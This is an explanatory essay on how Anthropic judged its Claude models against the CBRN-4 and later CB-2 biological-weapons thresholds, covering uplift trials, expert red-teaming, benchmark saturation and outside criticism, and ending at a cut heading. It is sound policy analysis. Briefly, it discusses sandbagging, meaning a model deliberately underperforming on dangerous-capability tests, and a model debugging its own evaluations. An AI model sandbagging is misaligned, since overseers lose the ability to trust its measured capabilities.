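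Red-teaming showed a clearer change. Anthropic had an expert question the model for two days, as it had for Opus 4. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5, unlike earlier models, generated some creative ideas that the expert judged credible for enhanced biological threats. It also made fewer critical errors. Anthropic called this a "preliminary early warning sign" and planned more testing.

This finding is directly relevant to CBRN-4, because "novel weapons design" is the first example of uplift in the threshold's definition. A credible idea is still far from a working design, and a state program with its own specialists probably has many already. One expert's judgment is also weak evidence either way. But Anthropic had used the equivalent two-day session to support the rule-out for Opus 4, so it could hardly ignore a worse result from the same kind of test.

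The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also red-teamed Opus 4.5. It had access to the model for a week and spent at least two or three days testing it. Anthropic wrote that CAISI assessed whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and propose novel ideas for biological threats. Anthropic did not publish CAISI's findings and wrote only that red-teaming by various third parties had shown "some increase in risk, but not enough to require additional protections".

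Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 was as good as or slightly better than its predecessors on most of the automated tests, but "meaningfully more helpful" in the expert trial. If Anthropic had run only the two automated tests it used for Sonnet 4.5, it would have found the same number of crossed bounds and a small rise in the creative biology score, and it could have written the same confident conclusion. Some of the fall in confidence between September and November therefore came from better testing. The trial compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4, not Sonnet 4.5, so Sonnet 4.5 may already have had part of the improvement in September, when Anthropic had no test that could detect it.

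### Two reasons for doubt

Anthropic gave two reasons for its reduced confidence. First, the model was approaching or passing high levels on its rule-out tests, so a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Second, Anthropic had a limited understanding of the state programs in question, the abilities that would matter to them, and how those abilities would translate into real-world risk. It said this limited understanding accounted for "a large part" of its uncertainty.

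Anthropic attributed this partly to "information access restrictions". It did not elaborate, but governments presumably keep most of what they know about foreign weapons programs secret. Better tests of the model cannot supply that information. A company can measure precisely how much Claude helps a virologist write a protocol and still not know whether difficulty writing protocols is holding a given program back.

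Anthropic understood the threat no better in May, when it described its work on the subject as preliminary, yet it was confident in ruling out CBRN-4 for Opus 4. Uncertainty about the threshold matters less when a model is weak, because a model that fails at most expert tasks is probably below CBRN-4 wherever the threshold is. Once a model does well at many of those tasks, the verdict depends on exactly where the threshold is, and Anthropic could not determine that.

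The threat is poorly understood, which also limits what the test results can show. Anthropic did not base the twofold limit in the expert trial on an estimate of what a state program needs, and it described a result above the limit as a signal of growing capability, not as evidence that the model had crossed CBRN-4. The uplift of 1.97 was just under the limit, but a result slightly above or below it could not show whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic did base its limits for the novice trial on an analysis of real-world risk.

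This creates a problem under the RSP, which required Anthropic either to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the main threats or to treat the model as having passed the threshold. It is hard to see how Anthropic could make that case while saying it has a limited understanding of the actors and capabilities involved.

One possible defense is that the RSP does not define "compelling" and leaves the decision to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They could have decided that incomplete knowledge was enough to rule out CBRN-4 for a model whose protocols still contained several fatal errors. If the policy required full knowledge of secret weapons programs, no private company could rule out CBRN-4 for any model. But Anthropic did not make this argument in the system card, so readers have to guess how it reconciled its doubts with the requirement.

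Anthropic was also struggling to rule out AI R&D-4, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but it treated that threshold differently in the same document. It committed to writing sabotage risk reports, to the standard AI R&D-4 requires, for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It already had the ASL-3 security that AI R&D-4 requires, so it would comply with the RSP whether or not a model had reached the threshold.

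With Opus 4, Anthropic could respond to doubt about CBRN-3 by switching on protections it had already prepared. It could not do this for CBRN-4, because it had not written the ASL-4 Standards and expected their security requirements to be much harder to meet. It offered only to prioritize work on "threat models, evaluations, tests, and safeguards".

### First-tier and second-tier programs

When Anthropic explained its uncertainty, it described CBRN-4 as lifting a second-tier state bioweapons program to the "sophistication and success" of a first-tier one. Anthropic's policy defines CBRN-4 only as substantial uplift to a moderately resourced program, without specifying a level the program has to reach.

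The system card's version covers only biological weapons, which matches what Anthropic tested. It also seems to set a higher bar than the RSP. Suppose a program needs ten years to develop a known weapon, and a model cuts this to five. The RSP names a substantial acceleration of existing processes as one form of substantial uplift, so the model would very likely cross CBRN-4. But if the program were still far behind the best in the world, the model would not cross the threshold under the system card's wording.

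The higher bar had a precedent in the appendix to the RSP, where a working definition ends at the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. Anthropic may have meant the sentence as a short paraphrase of that definition. Elsewhere in the same system card, it repeated the policy's broader wording, including the three examples of uplift. There is no sign that Anthropic intended to change the threshold, which would have required a formal revision of the RSP.

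The rule-out for Opus 4.5 is fairly convincing by the first-tier standard, because nothing in the results suggests that the model could make a mediocre program world-class. It is less convincing by the broader standard. Experts who score twice as high on a demanding written task might well work substantially faster, and Anthropic did not test whether they did. The system card also refers to "success", and no written test can measure whether a weapons program succeeds.

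### "Significantly far away" in the same document

The Opus 4.5 system card also contains a more confident statement about CBRN-4. In the section that introduces the weapons tests, Anthropic wrote, "we judge that current models are significantly far away from the CBRN-4 threshold." The wording closely resembles that of the Claude 4 system card from May. The statement appears more than a hundred pages after Anthropic called the rule-out less clear than it would like.

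Anthropic most likely carried the sentence over from earlier documents. In September, it had written that "we currently believe our models are significantly far away" from the threshold, in a paragraph otherwise almost identical to the one in November. The November paragraph discusses CBRN-4 in general and mentions none of Opus 4.5's results.

The two statements could also both be sincere, since Anthropic could believe that a model is probably far from a threshold while being unsure of it. This reading is somewhat strained, because Anthropic also expected that a clear rule-out might soon be impossible. If the model was significantly far away in any ordinary sense, the next one should not have been so hard to judge.

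The mismatch makes the phrase "significantly far away" poor evidence of what Anthropic believed in November. The passage about Opus 4.5 deserves more weight, since it discusses that model's results and explains the reasoning. The repeated phrase also makes the decline in confidence look less orderly than it does when comparing only one quotation from May with one from November. The mismatch does not show that Anthropic was hiding its doubts, which it put in the opening section of the system card, or that it secretly thought Opus 4.5 was close to the threshold.

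It also matters which statement represents Anthropic's view because, to deploy a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to confirm that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next set of thresholds. In its conclusion about Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote only that the model "does not cross" CBRN-4. This is a weaker claim, since it would also be true of a model just below the threshold. The older, general statement comes closest to what the policy required.

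The same problem affects Anthropic's reason for leaving targeted attacks by states out of its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic had said the model would not "meaningfully" increase states' ability to do harm, but it had now found that Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful to experts than earlier models. Although help with a written protocol is not the same as an increased ability to do harm, the finding made the exclusion harder to justify than it had been in May.

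Anthropic (2026) conveys less of this uncertainty in its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its system cards. It keeps the warning that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible", but leaves out the statement that this rule-out was less clear and the admission that the company does not understand the threat well. The summary therefore presents the difficulty as a future problem, although Anthropic had already run into it.

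### Ryan Greenblatt's criticism

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought Anthropic was very likely right that Opus 4.5 was below CBRN-4, but he considered the published evidence weak. He would have been much less sure if he had relied only on the system card.

On biology, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic seemed to depend mostly on the expert trial. The model came extremely close to the limit in that trial, the test was on paper, and it was unclear how much confidence the result deserved. His own confidence came largely from assuming that Opus 4.5 was a fairly continuous step from earlier models, without a big increase in scale, and from other evidence of its general abilities, such as METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. He also relied on guesses, which he admitted were hard to explain to others, about how Anthropic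 had run its tests.

His reading of the biology evidence is mostly right. Without the trial, Anthropic had three computational tasks that the model still failed and a red-teaming result that Anthropic described as an early warning. But he may have given too little weight to the critical failures. They were further from their limit than the uplift was from its limit, and they are more clearly related to whether a protocol would work.

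Greenblatt blamed Anthropic for some of this and the difficulty of the problem for the rest. He still thought the company was probably doing better than most of its competitors. He suggested it would be reasonable for Anthropic to say openly that good capability tests were too hard, that it had other priorities, and that it was offering a best guess with little assurance. For biology in particular, he wanted outside reviewers to examine the tests and give their own judgment of the situation, because the public could not make much sense of the results. Outside review would also help with the secrecy problem, since reviewers with access to classified information might know what a state program lacks.

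One commenter replied that the assumption of continuity might be wrong. Anthropic had plausibly given Opus 4.5 much more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers than it gave Opus 4 or 4.1, the commenter argued, because it probably had better hardware for training a large model this way. The commenter took the lower price of Opus 4.5 as a sign of the new hardware. This was speculation, but Greenblatt's position is weaker if outsiders don't know how a company trained a model, because they then can't be confident that it resembles the previous one. The expert trial is some evidence that Opus 4.5 differed from its predecessor.

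Anthropic had conceded part of the criticism in advance by describing its own doubts and promising more work on threats and tests. That did not meet the request for outside judgment. CAISI was the obvious body to provide it, but its findings remained unpublished.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, reached a similar position. He accepted that the model did not need ASL-4 protections, but noted that 1.97 is not much less than 2 and that the range of results was starting to include the limit. He also objected to the missing CAISI results. More broadly, he argued that when a model passes a rule-out test, the company needs a new test to replace it and should not fall back on its leaders' impressions. He wanted more people to have the power to veto a release.

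thezvi also quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought Opus 4.5 was safe enough but saw "a concerning shift from benchmarks to vibes". This describes the AI R&D-4 decision better than the one on CBRN-4. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic fell back on a survey of its own employees. For CBRN-4, it added a controlled trial with limits set in advance, which is stronger evidence than any of the automated tests it had used before. Judgment came in afterwards, when Anthropic had to decide what a result just short of the limit meant for a threat it did not understand well.

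## How was CBRN-4 ruled out for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6?

Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, mainly because experts who used the model still produced flawed work. Anthropic could no longer rely on its automated tests, because Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them to rule anything out. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on February 17, Anthropic ran only automated tests and otherwise relied on its evidence from Opus 4.6. Both decisions came shortly before the company rewrote its policy and dropped CBRN-4.

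### The two verdicts

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 "does not cross the CBRN-4 threshold" and released it under ASL-3. As with Opus 4.5, it said the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like because its understanding of state programs was limited. It added that the margin for future rule-outs "is narrowing".

Anthropic did change one sentence about CBRN-4. In the Opus 4.5 system card, it had described current models as "significantly far away" from the threshold, which conflicted with its doubts elsewhere in the document. In the Opus 4.6 card, it wrote only that current models "are short of" the threshold. The new wording is more consistent but doesn't indicate how far away the models are, even though the RSP still required a model released under ASL-3 to be "sufficiently far away" from the next thresholds.

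Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 4.6 would probably provide "a lower or equal degree of uplift" compared with Opus 4.6, and so did not cross CBRN-4 either. Anthropic repeated a general warning that confident rule-outs were becoming "increasingly difficult". The passage on weapons does not mention the doubts about Opus 4.6, although the argument depends on that model's rule-out.

### The creative biology trial

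The new evidence for Opus 4.6 came from a trial of creative work. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could raise researchers with a strong background in molecular biology to the level of world-class experts. That improvement is close to the working definition of CBRN-4 in the RSP's appendix, though the definition's starting point is a team of entry-level PhD biologists.

Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology took part. Some could use Claude with web search and extended thinking, while a control group had only the internet. Each had up to 20 hours over three days to write a detailed report on a novel biological workflow. Several experts, including former government personnel, graded the reports independently.

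Before the trial, Anthropic registered what would count as a worrying result. The groups with the model would have to do significantly better than the control group, and at least some participants would have to succeed fully at the task.

The assisted participants scored about twice as high as the control group and wrote more of the high-scoring reports. But the graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model offered "meaningful acceleration for biological research and brainstorming", but not the creative leap that a novel threat would require.

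The first half of the registered condition was therefore met or nearly met, so the rule-out depended on the second half. That was reasonable, because a program needs at least one plan that works, and a higher average among unworkable plans may help little. But it is hard to decide when a plan has fully succeeded. Anthropic described the same trial slightly differently in its Risk Report, a new type of document published later in February. It wrote that no example was "uniformly concerning for all experts", but that some experts had found some examples concerning.

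If a plan counts only when every grader agrees, one skeptic can prevent a warning. Specialists often disagree about whether an untried idea would work, and the ideas they disagree about may include the original ones. A state program could settle the disagreement by testing the idea in a laboratory. Anthropic did not publish how many graders found each plan worrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the result was close.

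Anthropic also found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in this trial. This is weak evidence that the two models are equally useful, because with only ten people in each group, the trial could have missed a difference even if Opus 4.6 was noticeably more helpful. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 times the typical spread between participants.

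### The second virology trial

Anthropic also repeated the virology trial it had introduced with Opus 4.5, in which experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged a score of 52% and 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18.

Anthropic featured this trial prominently in its verdict. It wrote that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with lower scores and more critical errors, and that the resulting protocols were still not viable. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is much weaker than that summary suggests, because participants in the three trials had different amounts of time.

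| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days |
| Average score with the model | 50% | 52% | 61% |
| Average critical failures with the model | 8.4 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

Each increase in the time allowed came with higher scores and fewer failures. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than Opus 4.5, or its users may have done worse because they had no fourth day to find their mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged in its detailed account that the different conditions might explain some of the differences in results, but left this out of its conclusion.

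Comparing each assisted group with its own control group would help, since both had the same amount of time. Anthropic had done this for Opus 4.5, whose uplift of 1.97 was just under a limit of 2. In its written account of the new trial, Anthropic compared the assisted groups' averages across models and did not mention the limit of 2. It had also revised the Opus 4.5 results without explanation. In November, it had reported an average of 66.8% and 5.8 critical failures.

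Anthropic still treated a low average number of critical failures as a warning sign, but it lowered the threshold from fewer than 4.5 to fewer than 1.8 after more analysis and advice from experts. It thought the new threshold better represented the obstacles people meet when they take a complex protocol into a laboratory. Because fewer failures mean a more capable model, the change makes the warning harder to trigger. It did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds.

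A simple calculation supports lowering the limit from 4.5 to 1.8. Suppose a protocol can fail at 18 points, each equally likely to fail and independent of the others. About one protocol in 180 would have no failures if the average were 4.5, compared with about one in seven if it were 1.8. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, as Anthropic had suggested in November, a group at the old limit would still produce almost nothing usable.

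The same calculation shows that Anthropic gave up some early warning. The old limit would have triggered a warning while nearly all protocols still failed, leaving time to prepare stronger safeguards. With the new limit, the warning might come only when a fair number of experts could already write a protocol with no critical failures. The change also raised the apparent margin for Opus 4.6 from 2.1 failures to 4.8, although the model was the same.

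In the Risk Report, Anthropic gave the average for Opus 4.6 as 5.6 failures instead of 6.6. This is probably a mistake, since 5.6 is the revised figure for Opus 4.5. The changelog in the March edition of the system card lists no corrections to the weapons results. Both numbers are well above 1.8.

### Red-teaming by experts and the US government

For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported the opinion of one expert who questioned each model for two days. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic consulted more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers. They looked at the whole process of developing a biological weapon and judged whether the model would meaningfully help people trying to cause large-scale harm.

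The panel generally found Opus 4.6 useful for working faster and more broadly. The model summarized literature well and produced many ideas quickly, but it did not consistently offer insights beyond the published science. It also invented citations, agreed too readily with users, and presented good and bad ideas with similar confidence.

This is better evidence than one person's opinion, and it is relevant to the warning sign from November, when the expert found some of Opus 4.5's creative ideas credible. But the finding is that Opus 4.6 was not "consistently" creative, so it could still produce an occasional good idea. Poor judgment about which ideas are promising would also hinder a state program less than it would a novice, because the program employs people who can judge the ideas themselves. The other faults would slow down even specialists, especially if the model's answers reinforced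 a mistake.

Anthropic estimated from the panel's findings and "quantitative risk modeling" that the uplift was below the ASL-4 threshold. It did not publish the model or its assumptions. Such an estimate requires some view of what state programs lack, which Anthropic admitted it understood poorly.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested Opus 4.6 for one week with other government partners. It assessed whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and actionable ideas to biology experts "in a national security context". Anthropic described what was assessed in the system card but did not give the results. As with Opus 4.5, the public therefore cannot see what may be the most relevant evidence.

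### The limits that Opus 4.6 exceeded

Anthropic wrote that its automated ASL-4 benchmarks were "largely saturated" and no longer gave a meaningful signal for a rule-out. The most important of the saturated benchmarks were six computational biology tasks. Opus 4.6 was the first model to cross the lower bound on all six. According to the Risk Report, it also crossed the upper bound on three, which by Anthropic's definition means it was succeeding at those tasks.

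| Evidence | Limit or reference point | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology tasks | A lower bound for each task | Crossed on 6 of 6 | Crossed on 3 of 6 |
| Creative biology questions | No passing score, biology PhDs averaged 14% on a subset | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| BioMysteryBench | Human expert baseline of 57.3% | 61.5% | Not among the ASL-4 tests |
| Creative biology trial | Significant uplift and some full successes | About twice the control score, no full success | Not run |
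| Virology protocol trial | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | 6.6 | Not run |
| Expert red-teaming | No numerical limit | Judged below ASL-4 | Not run |

BioMysteryBench, developed by Anthropic, tests whether a model can answer questions about unprocessed biological data that require both computation and reasoning. It measures beneficial research skills and does not directly measure the ability to help with weapons. Opus 4.5 had scored 48.8%, below the human experts, so this was another test that could have helped rule out CBRN-4 for the older model but not for the newer one.

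None of this shows that Opus 4.6 reached CBRN-4, but Anthropic now had to show by other means what the model still lacked. It emphasized novelty and reliability. Participants did not produce outstanding new plans, their virology protocols contained fatal errors, and red-teamers found little real originality.

That reasoning applies better to novel weapons design than to the RSP's other two examples of uplift, which are substantially accelerating existing processes and dramatically reducing technical barriers. Anthropic's findings on those two were less reassuring. It described "meaningful acceleration" in the creative trial, and after the red-teaming it wrote that the model might reduce "certain tacit-knowledge barriers" and speed up research.

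The verdict therefore depends on meaningful acceleration being less than substantial acceleration, and on a reduction in certain barriers being less than a dramatic one. Both assumptions are plausible, but Anthropic published no measurement that distinguishes the lesser effect from the greater one. In both trials, participants had a fixed amount of time and graders assessed the quality of what they wrote. Such a trial can show that people do better work in three days, but not whether a model would let a program finish in half the time.

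### Claude Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 less than two weeks after Opus 4.6. It determined that Sonnet 4.6 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4.6, so the RSP required only a preliminary assessment. Anthropic ran automated tests for both CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 on several snapshots, including one helpful-only version, and reported the highest scores. It ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming.

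The tests aimed at CBRN-4 were the creative biology questions and the six computational tasks. Sonnet 4.6 scored almost as high as Opus 4.6 on the biology questions but clearly lower on the computational tasks. It performed much like Opus 4.5 on five of those tasks and like Opus 4.6 on the other.

Anthropic summarized these results badly. It wrote that Sonnet 4.6 had performed "below previously released models in all CBRN evaluations", but Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on the creative biology questions by 59.3% to 52.4% and Opus 4.6 on one of the long virology tasks by 84% to 79%. Anthropic also wrote that the model had not crossed the threshold on the computational test, although it had crossed the lower bound on three of the six tasks. The company seems to treat that test as passed only when a model crosses the lower bound on all six. It also misnamed the model "Sonnet Opus 4.6" in the sentence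 that gives the verdict.

Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic made the more careful claim that Sonnet 4.6 scored no higher than Opus 4.6 on most of the automated tests. That claim is accurate and supports a reasonable argument. If Sonnet 4.6 is no more useful to a state program than Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 is below CBRN-4, then Sonnet 4.6 is below it too. The tests were no longer useful for ruling out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6, but they could still help compare models.

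The argument has two weak points. Automated tests can miss differences that matter to experts, as earlier expert trials had shown when Opus 4 helped people considerably more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. And because the verdict on Sonnet 4.6 relies on a comparison with Opus 4.6, it can't be firmer than the verdict on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had just called less clear than it would like. Sonnet 4.6 was still probably the safer of the two, because its computational results were much lower.

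### Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought that the process behind it was "breaking down". The blogger, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, did not expect it to give the right answer reliably for a future Opus 5. Claude kept passing the tests that were supposed to rule abilities out, he argued, and Anthropic responded with surveys, after which its leaders proceeded "based on vibes".

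As with Opus 4.5, the complaint about surveys applies much more to AI R&D-4 than to CBRN-4. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, later made the related criticism that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research and development was very low. For CBRN-4, Anthropic relied on the two trials and a much larger panel of experts, so the judgment came from specialists who had worked with the model or graded the results.

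On biology, thezvi found it reasonable to stay at ASL-3 if Anthropic's results were taken at face value, but he was suspicious of them. Opus 4.6 had improved on harmless tests but, he thought, not on dangerous ones, and he wanted to know why. He considered such mismatches one of the best ways to catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Anthropic had found no explicit sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, though it conceded that this check could miss a subtle form.

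The mismatch is smaller than he suggested. He counted the six computational tasks among the harmless tests, but they involve pathogens, and Opus 4.6 improved on them sharply. An improvement could easily have been missed in the virology trial, because participants had a day less than in the Opus 4.5 trial. On the long virology tasks, earlier models already scored around 90%, which left little room for improvement.

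Another possible explanation comes from the Risk Report, which disclosed that Anthropic had deliberately removed some training data to make its models less dangerous, and that this had "somewhat hampered" their abilities. The removal could hold down scores on dangerous topics while other biology scores rise. Anthropic did not say whether it had removed more data for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5, so the removal may not explain the difference between the two.

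The disclosure matters more for the rule-out itself, because the tests may have understated what a state, the attacker CBRN-4 describes, could get from a stolen copy of Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated attacker with the model's weights could plausibly undo the removal through finetuning. Testing a helpful-only version does not solve this problem, because taking away a model's refusals does not restore knowledge it never learned.

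thezvi also remarked that some people would call doubled performance "substantial uplift". The trial does not establish that much, since twice the score on a written report is not twice the progress toward a weapon. He took little comfort from the failure of the plans to work from start to finish, however, and this is a fair point about expert users, who could repair a flawed plan.

The speed of the process gives his broader worry some support. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyze results and fix problems "under time pressure". It did not believe this posed a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But it warned that teams in a hurry might accept changes they did not fully understand. The errors in the Sonnet 4.6 summary suggest that haste affected at least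 the written account.

thezvi's most serious criticism is about the threat model. Anthropic described its work on ASL-4 threats as "still preliminary" in May 2025 and again in February 2026, which thezvi called "flat out unacceptable" and close to a violation of the company's policy. The RSP required a compelling case that Anthropic had identified the most important threats, but Anthropic admitted in the Risk Report that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of the AI help most likely to matter. In the system card, it promised to invest more in threat models, tests and safeguards, as it had for Opus 4.5.

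If the charge is right, though, it is hard to reconcile with his approval of the release. A company that cannot make the required case has to treat the model as having crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, which was expected to require ASL-4 under the RSP. His position makes sense if he judged Opus 4.6 safe enough in practice, whatever the policy required. But he wanted new biology tests for ASL-4 before Anthropic moved on to an Opus 4.7 or 5.

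## What replaced CBRN-4 in 2026, and how were later models judged?

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with two thresholds that cover only chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. From April to September, it placed every major new model below CB-2. Claude Mythos 5 came closest to that threshold, in June. Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers who obtained it without its safeguards. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2 because, under a requirement it had introduced two weeks earlier, a model crosses that threshold only if it can stand in for rare experts.

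### The February rewrite

CB-1 is close to CBRN-3 because, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it still concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 differs much more from CBRN-4, and Anthropic changed it again in May.

| | CBRN-4 | CB-2 from February 2026 | CB-2 from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | "Threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
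| How much help | Substantially uplift their weapons development | Significantly help them make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
| Novelty | One of three examples of uplift | In the threshold's title only | Part of the definition |
| Weapon types | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological |
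| Consequence | None stated | Potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Potential harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Planned response | ASL-4 Standards "expected" | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Unchanged |

CB-2 covers more kinds of attacker than CBRN-4 did. State programs no longer appear by name, but they still count as threat actors, as does any private group that can hire experts.

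The replacement covers fewer kinds of help than CBRN-4 did. CBRN-4 covered a model that lets a state program build a known biological weapon in half the time. CB-2 probably doesn't cover such a model because it is about novel weapons, and CB-1 doesn't because it is about people with only basic training. In practice, a model that helped experts this much would probably help novices too, so it would get the CB-1 protections anyway. But Anthropic did not design those protections to stop a state from stealing the model.

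Nuclear and radiological weapons no longer have a threshold. The closest remaining threshold is for automated research, which lists weapons development among the fields that AI could dangerously speed up. For now, Anthropic tests models against that threshold only on AI research.

Anthropic also dropped the ASL-4 requirement, and it never wrote the ASL-4 Standards it had expected CBRN-4 to require. It decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", though it still uses "ASL-3" for protections it already has.

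In their place, the new policy has one column for Anthropic's plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections like ASL-3 to more kinds of use, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. The industry column is much more demanding and calls for a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the model's weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Security at that level should withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers.

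Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry column on its own. In its older policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By 2026, Anthropic had come to think that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but the change leaves CB-2 with much less force than CBRN-4 had on paper. In the new policy, Anthropic does promise to delay development in some competitive situations, but only for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, so crossing CB-2 alone would not trigger a delay.

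The rewrite also dropped the rule that Anthropic must treat a model as past a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. A model just short of CB-2 therefore counts as below it. In place of that rule, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold and how much risk remains after its safeguards. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain what the model changes.

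### Was the May change a clarification?

Version 3.3 took effect on May 26. Under it, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, has the same definition and explains its vaguer terms in footnotes. According to these, the specialist should be one of a small number of people, perhaps hundreds, and "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

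Anthropic described the change in two ways. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 presents it as a clarification rather than a substantive revision, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It had called the version 3.1 changes "mostly clarificatory", but it did not use that phrase for version 3.3.

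The changelog is more accurate. Suppose a model lets an expert team finish a devastating new weapon in half the time, but the team still needs a world-leading specialist to guide the work. That is significant help, so the model would have crossed the February threshold, but it would not cross the May one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, would cross the May threshold but not the February one, which required far greater damage.

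A clarification shouldn't change the outcome of a clear case, but this one reverses two, in opposite directions. The stricter expertise requirement probably matters more, because a model will likely speed up experts' work well before it can replace the best of them.

Anthropic's description still has some merit. The May text returns to the idea behind the working definition of CBRN-4, which was also about raising people with new PhDs to world-class level. It is easier to test than "significantly help", which could mean almost anything, because a tester can at least check whether a team with the model does as well as a team with a leading specialist. The reference to 2023 also gives every model the same baseline, which guards against the "frog-boiling" that had worried Anthropic when it compared each model with the one before.

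thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that path. He expects any frontier lab whose model technically crosses a threshold, in a way that seems harmless, to change the threshold or find some other way around it. He does not think a company should never loosen its rules, but wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

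In this case, a decision was pending when Anthropic changed the definition. It released Opus 4.8 on May 28 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The tests of Mythos 5 included several trials with people, so some of the testing was probably under way when the new definition took effect. That doesn't establish that Anthropic changed the definition because of the results, but the timing was poor because readers now have to wonder whether it did.

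### The models of April and May

| Model | Date | Judgment on novel weapons | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Risk low even with a public release, "with substantial uncertainty" | Expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and an automated design test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Below CB-2 | Weaker overall than Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Below CB-2 | Weaker overall than Mythos Preview |
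| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Below CB-2, but "much less clear" | Weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Below CB-2 | No more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | The weaknesses of Mythos 5, and two more |

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0, and Anthropic did not release it to the public. *Section 1* of a third-party summary of the system card reports the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons would be low even with a public release. The CBRN-4 verdicts had been about models' abilities rather than the level of risk. *Section 2* explains that Anthropic now put less weight on yes-or-no findings about thresholds and more on overall risk.

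Anthropic again used red-teaming and the virology protocol trial, and added a trial in which people developed catastrophic scenarios. It no longer used the older automated tests for state-level help, and now worked with Dyno Therapeutics on a task about biological sequences. The model gets a small set of measurements without being told what they represent. It then predicts the values for other sequences and designs new sequences that should score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

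Unlike the earlier tests, this one uses unpublished data, so a model can't recall the answers from its training, and it has a proper human baseline. Anthropic set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of the human scores and another at the best human score. But Anthropic considers success on this task "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel sequences, which is itself only an early step toward a weapon.

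Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did not advance what Anthropic calls its capability frontier, so both were easier to judge than Mythos Preview. Both also showed a weakness in a second test from Dyno, in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a protein shell from a harmless virus used in gene therapy will still assemble correctly. The two Opus models did worse when Anthropic also gave them data from a related but different source, which could mislead a careless analyst. Mythos Preview also did worse, but by a smaller margin. Anthropic took this as a sign that its models were capable with the right tools but had poor judgment about which tools to use.

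### Mythos 5

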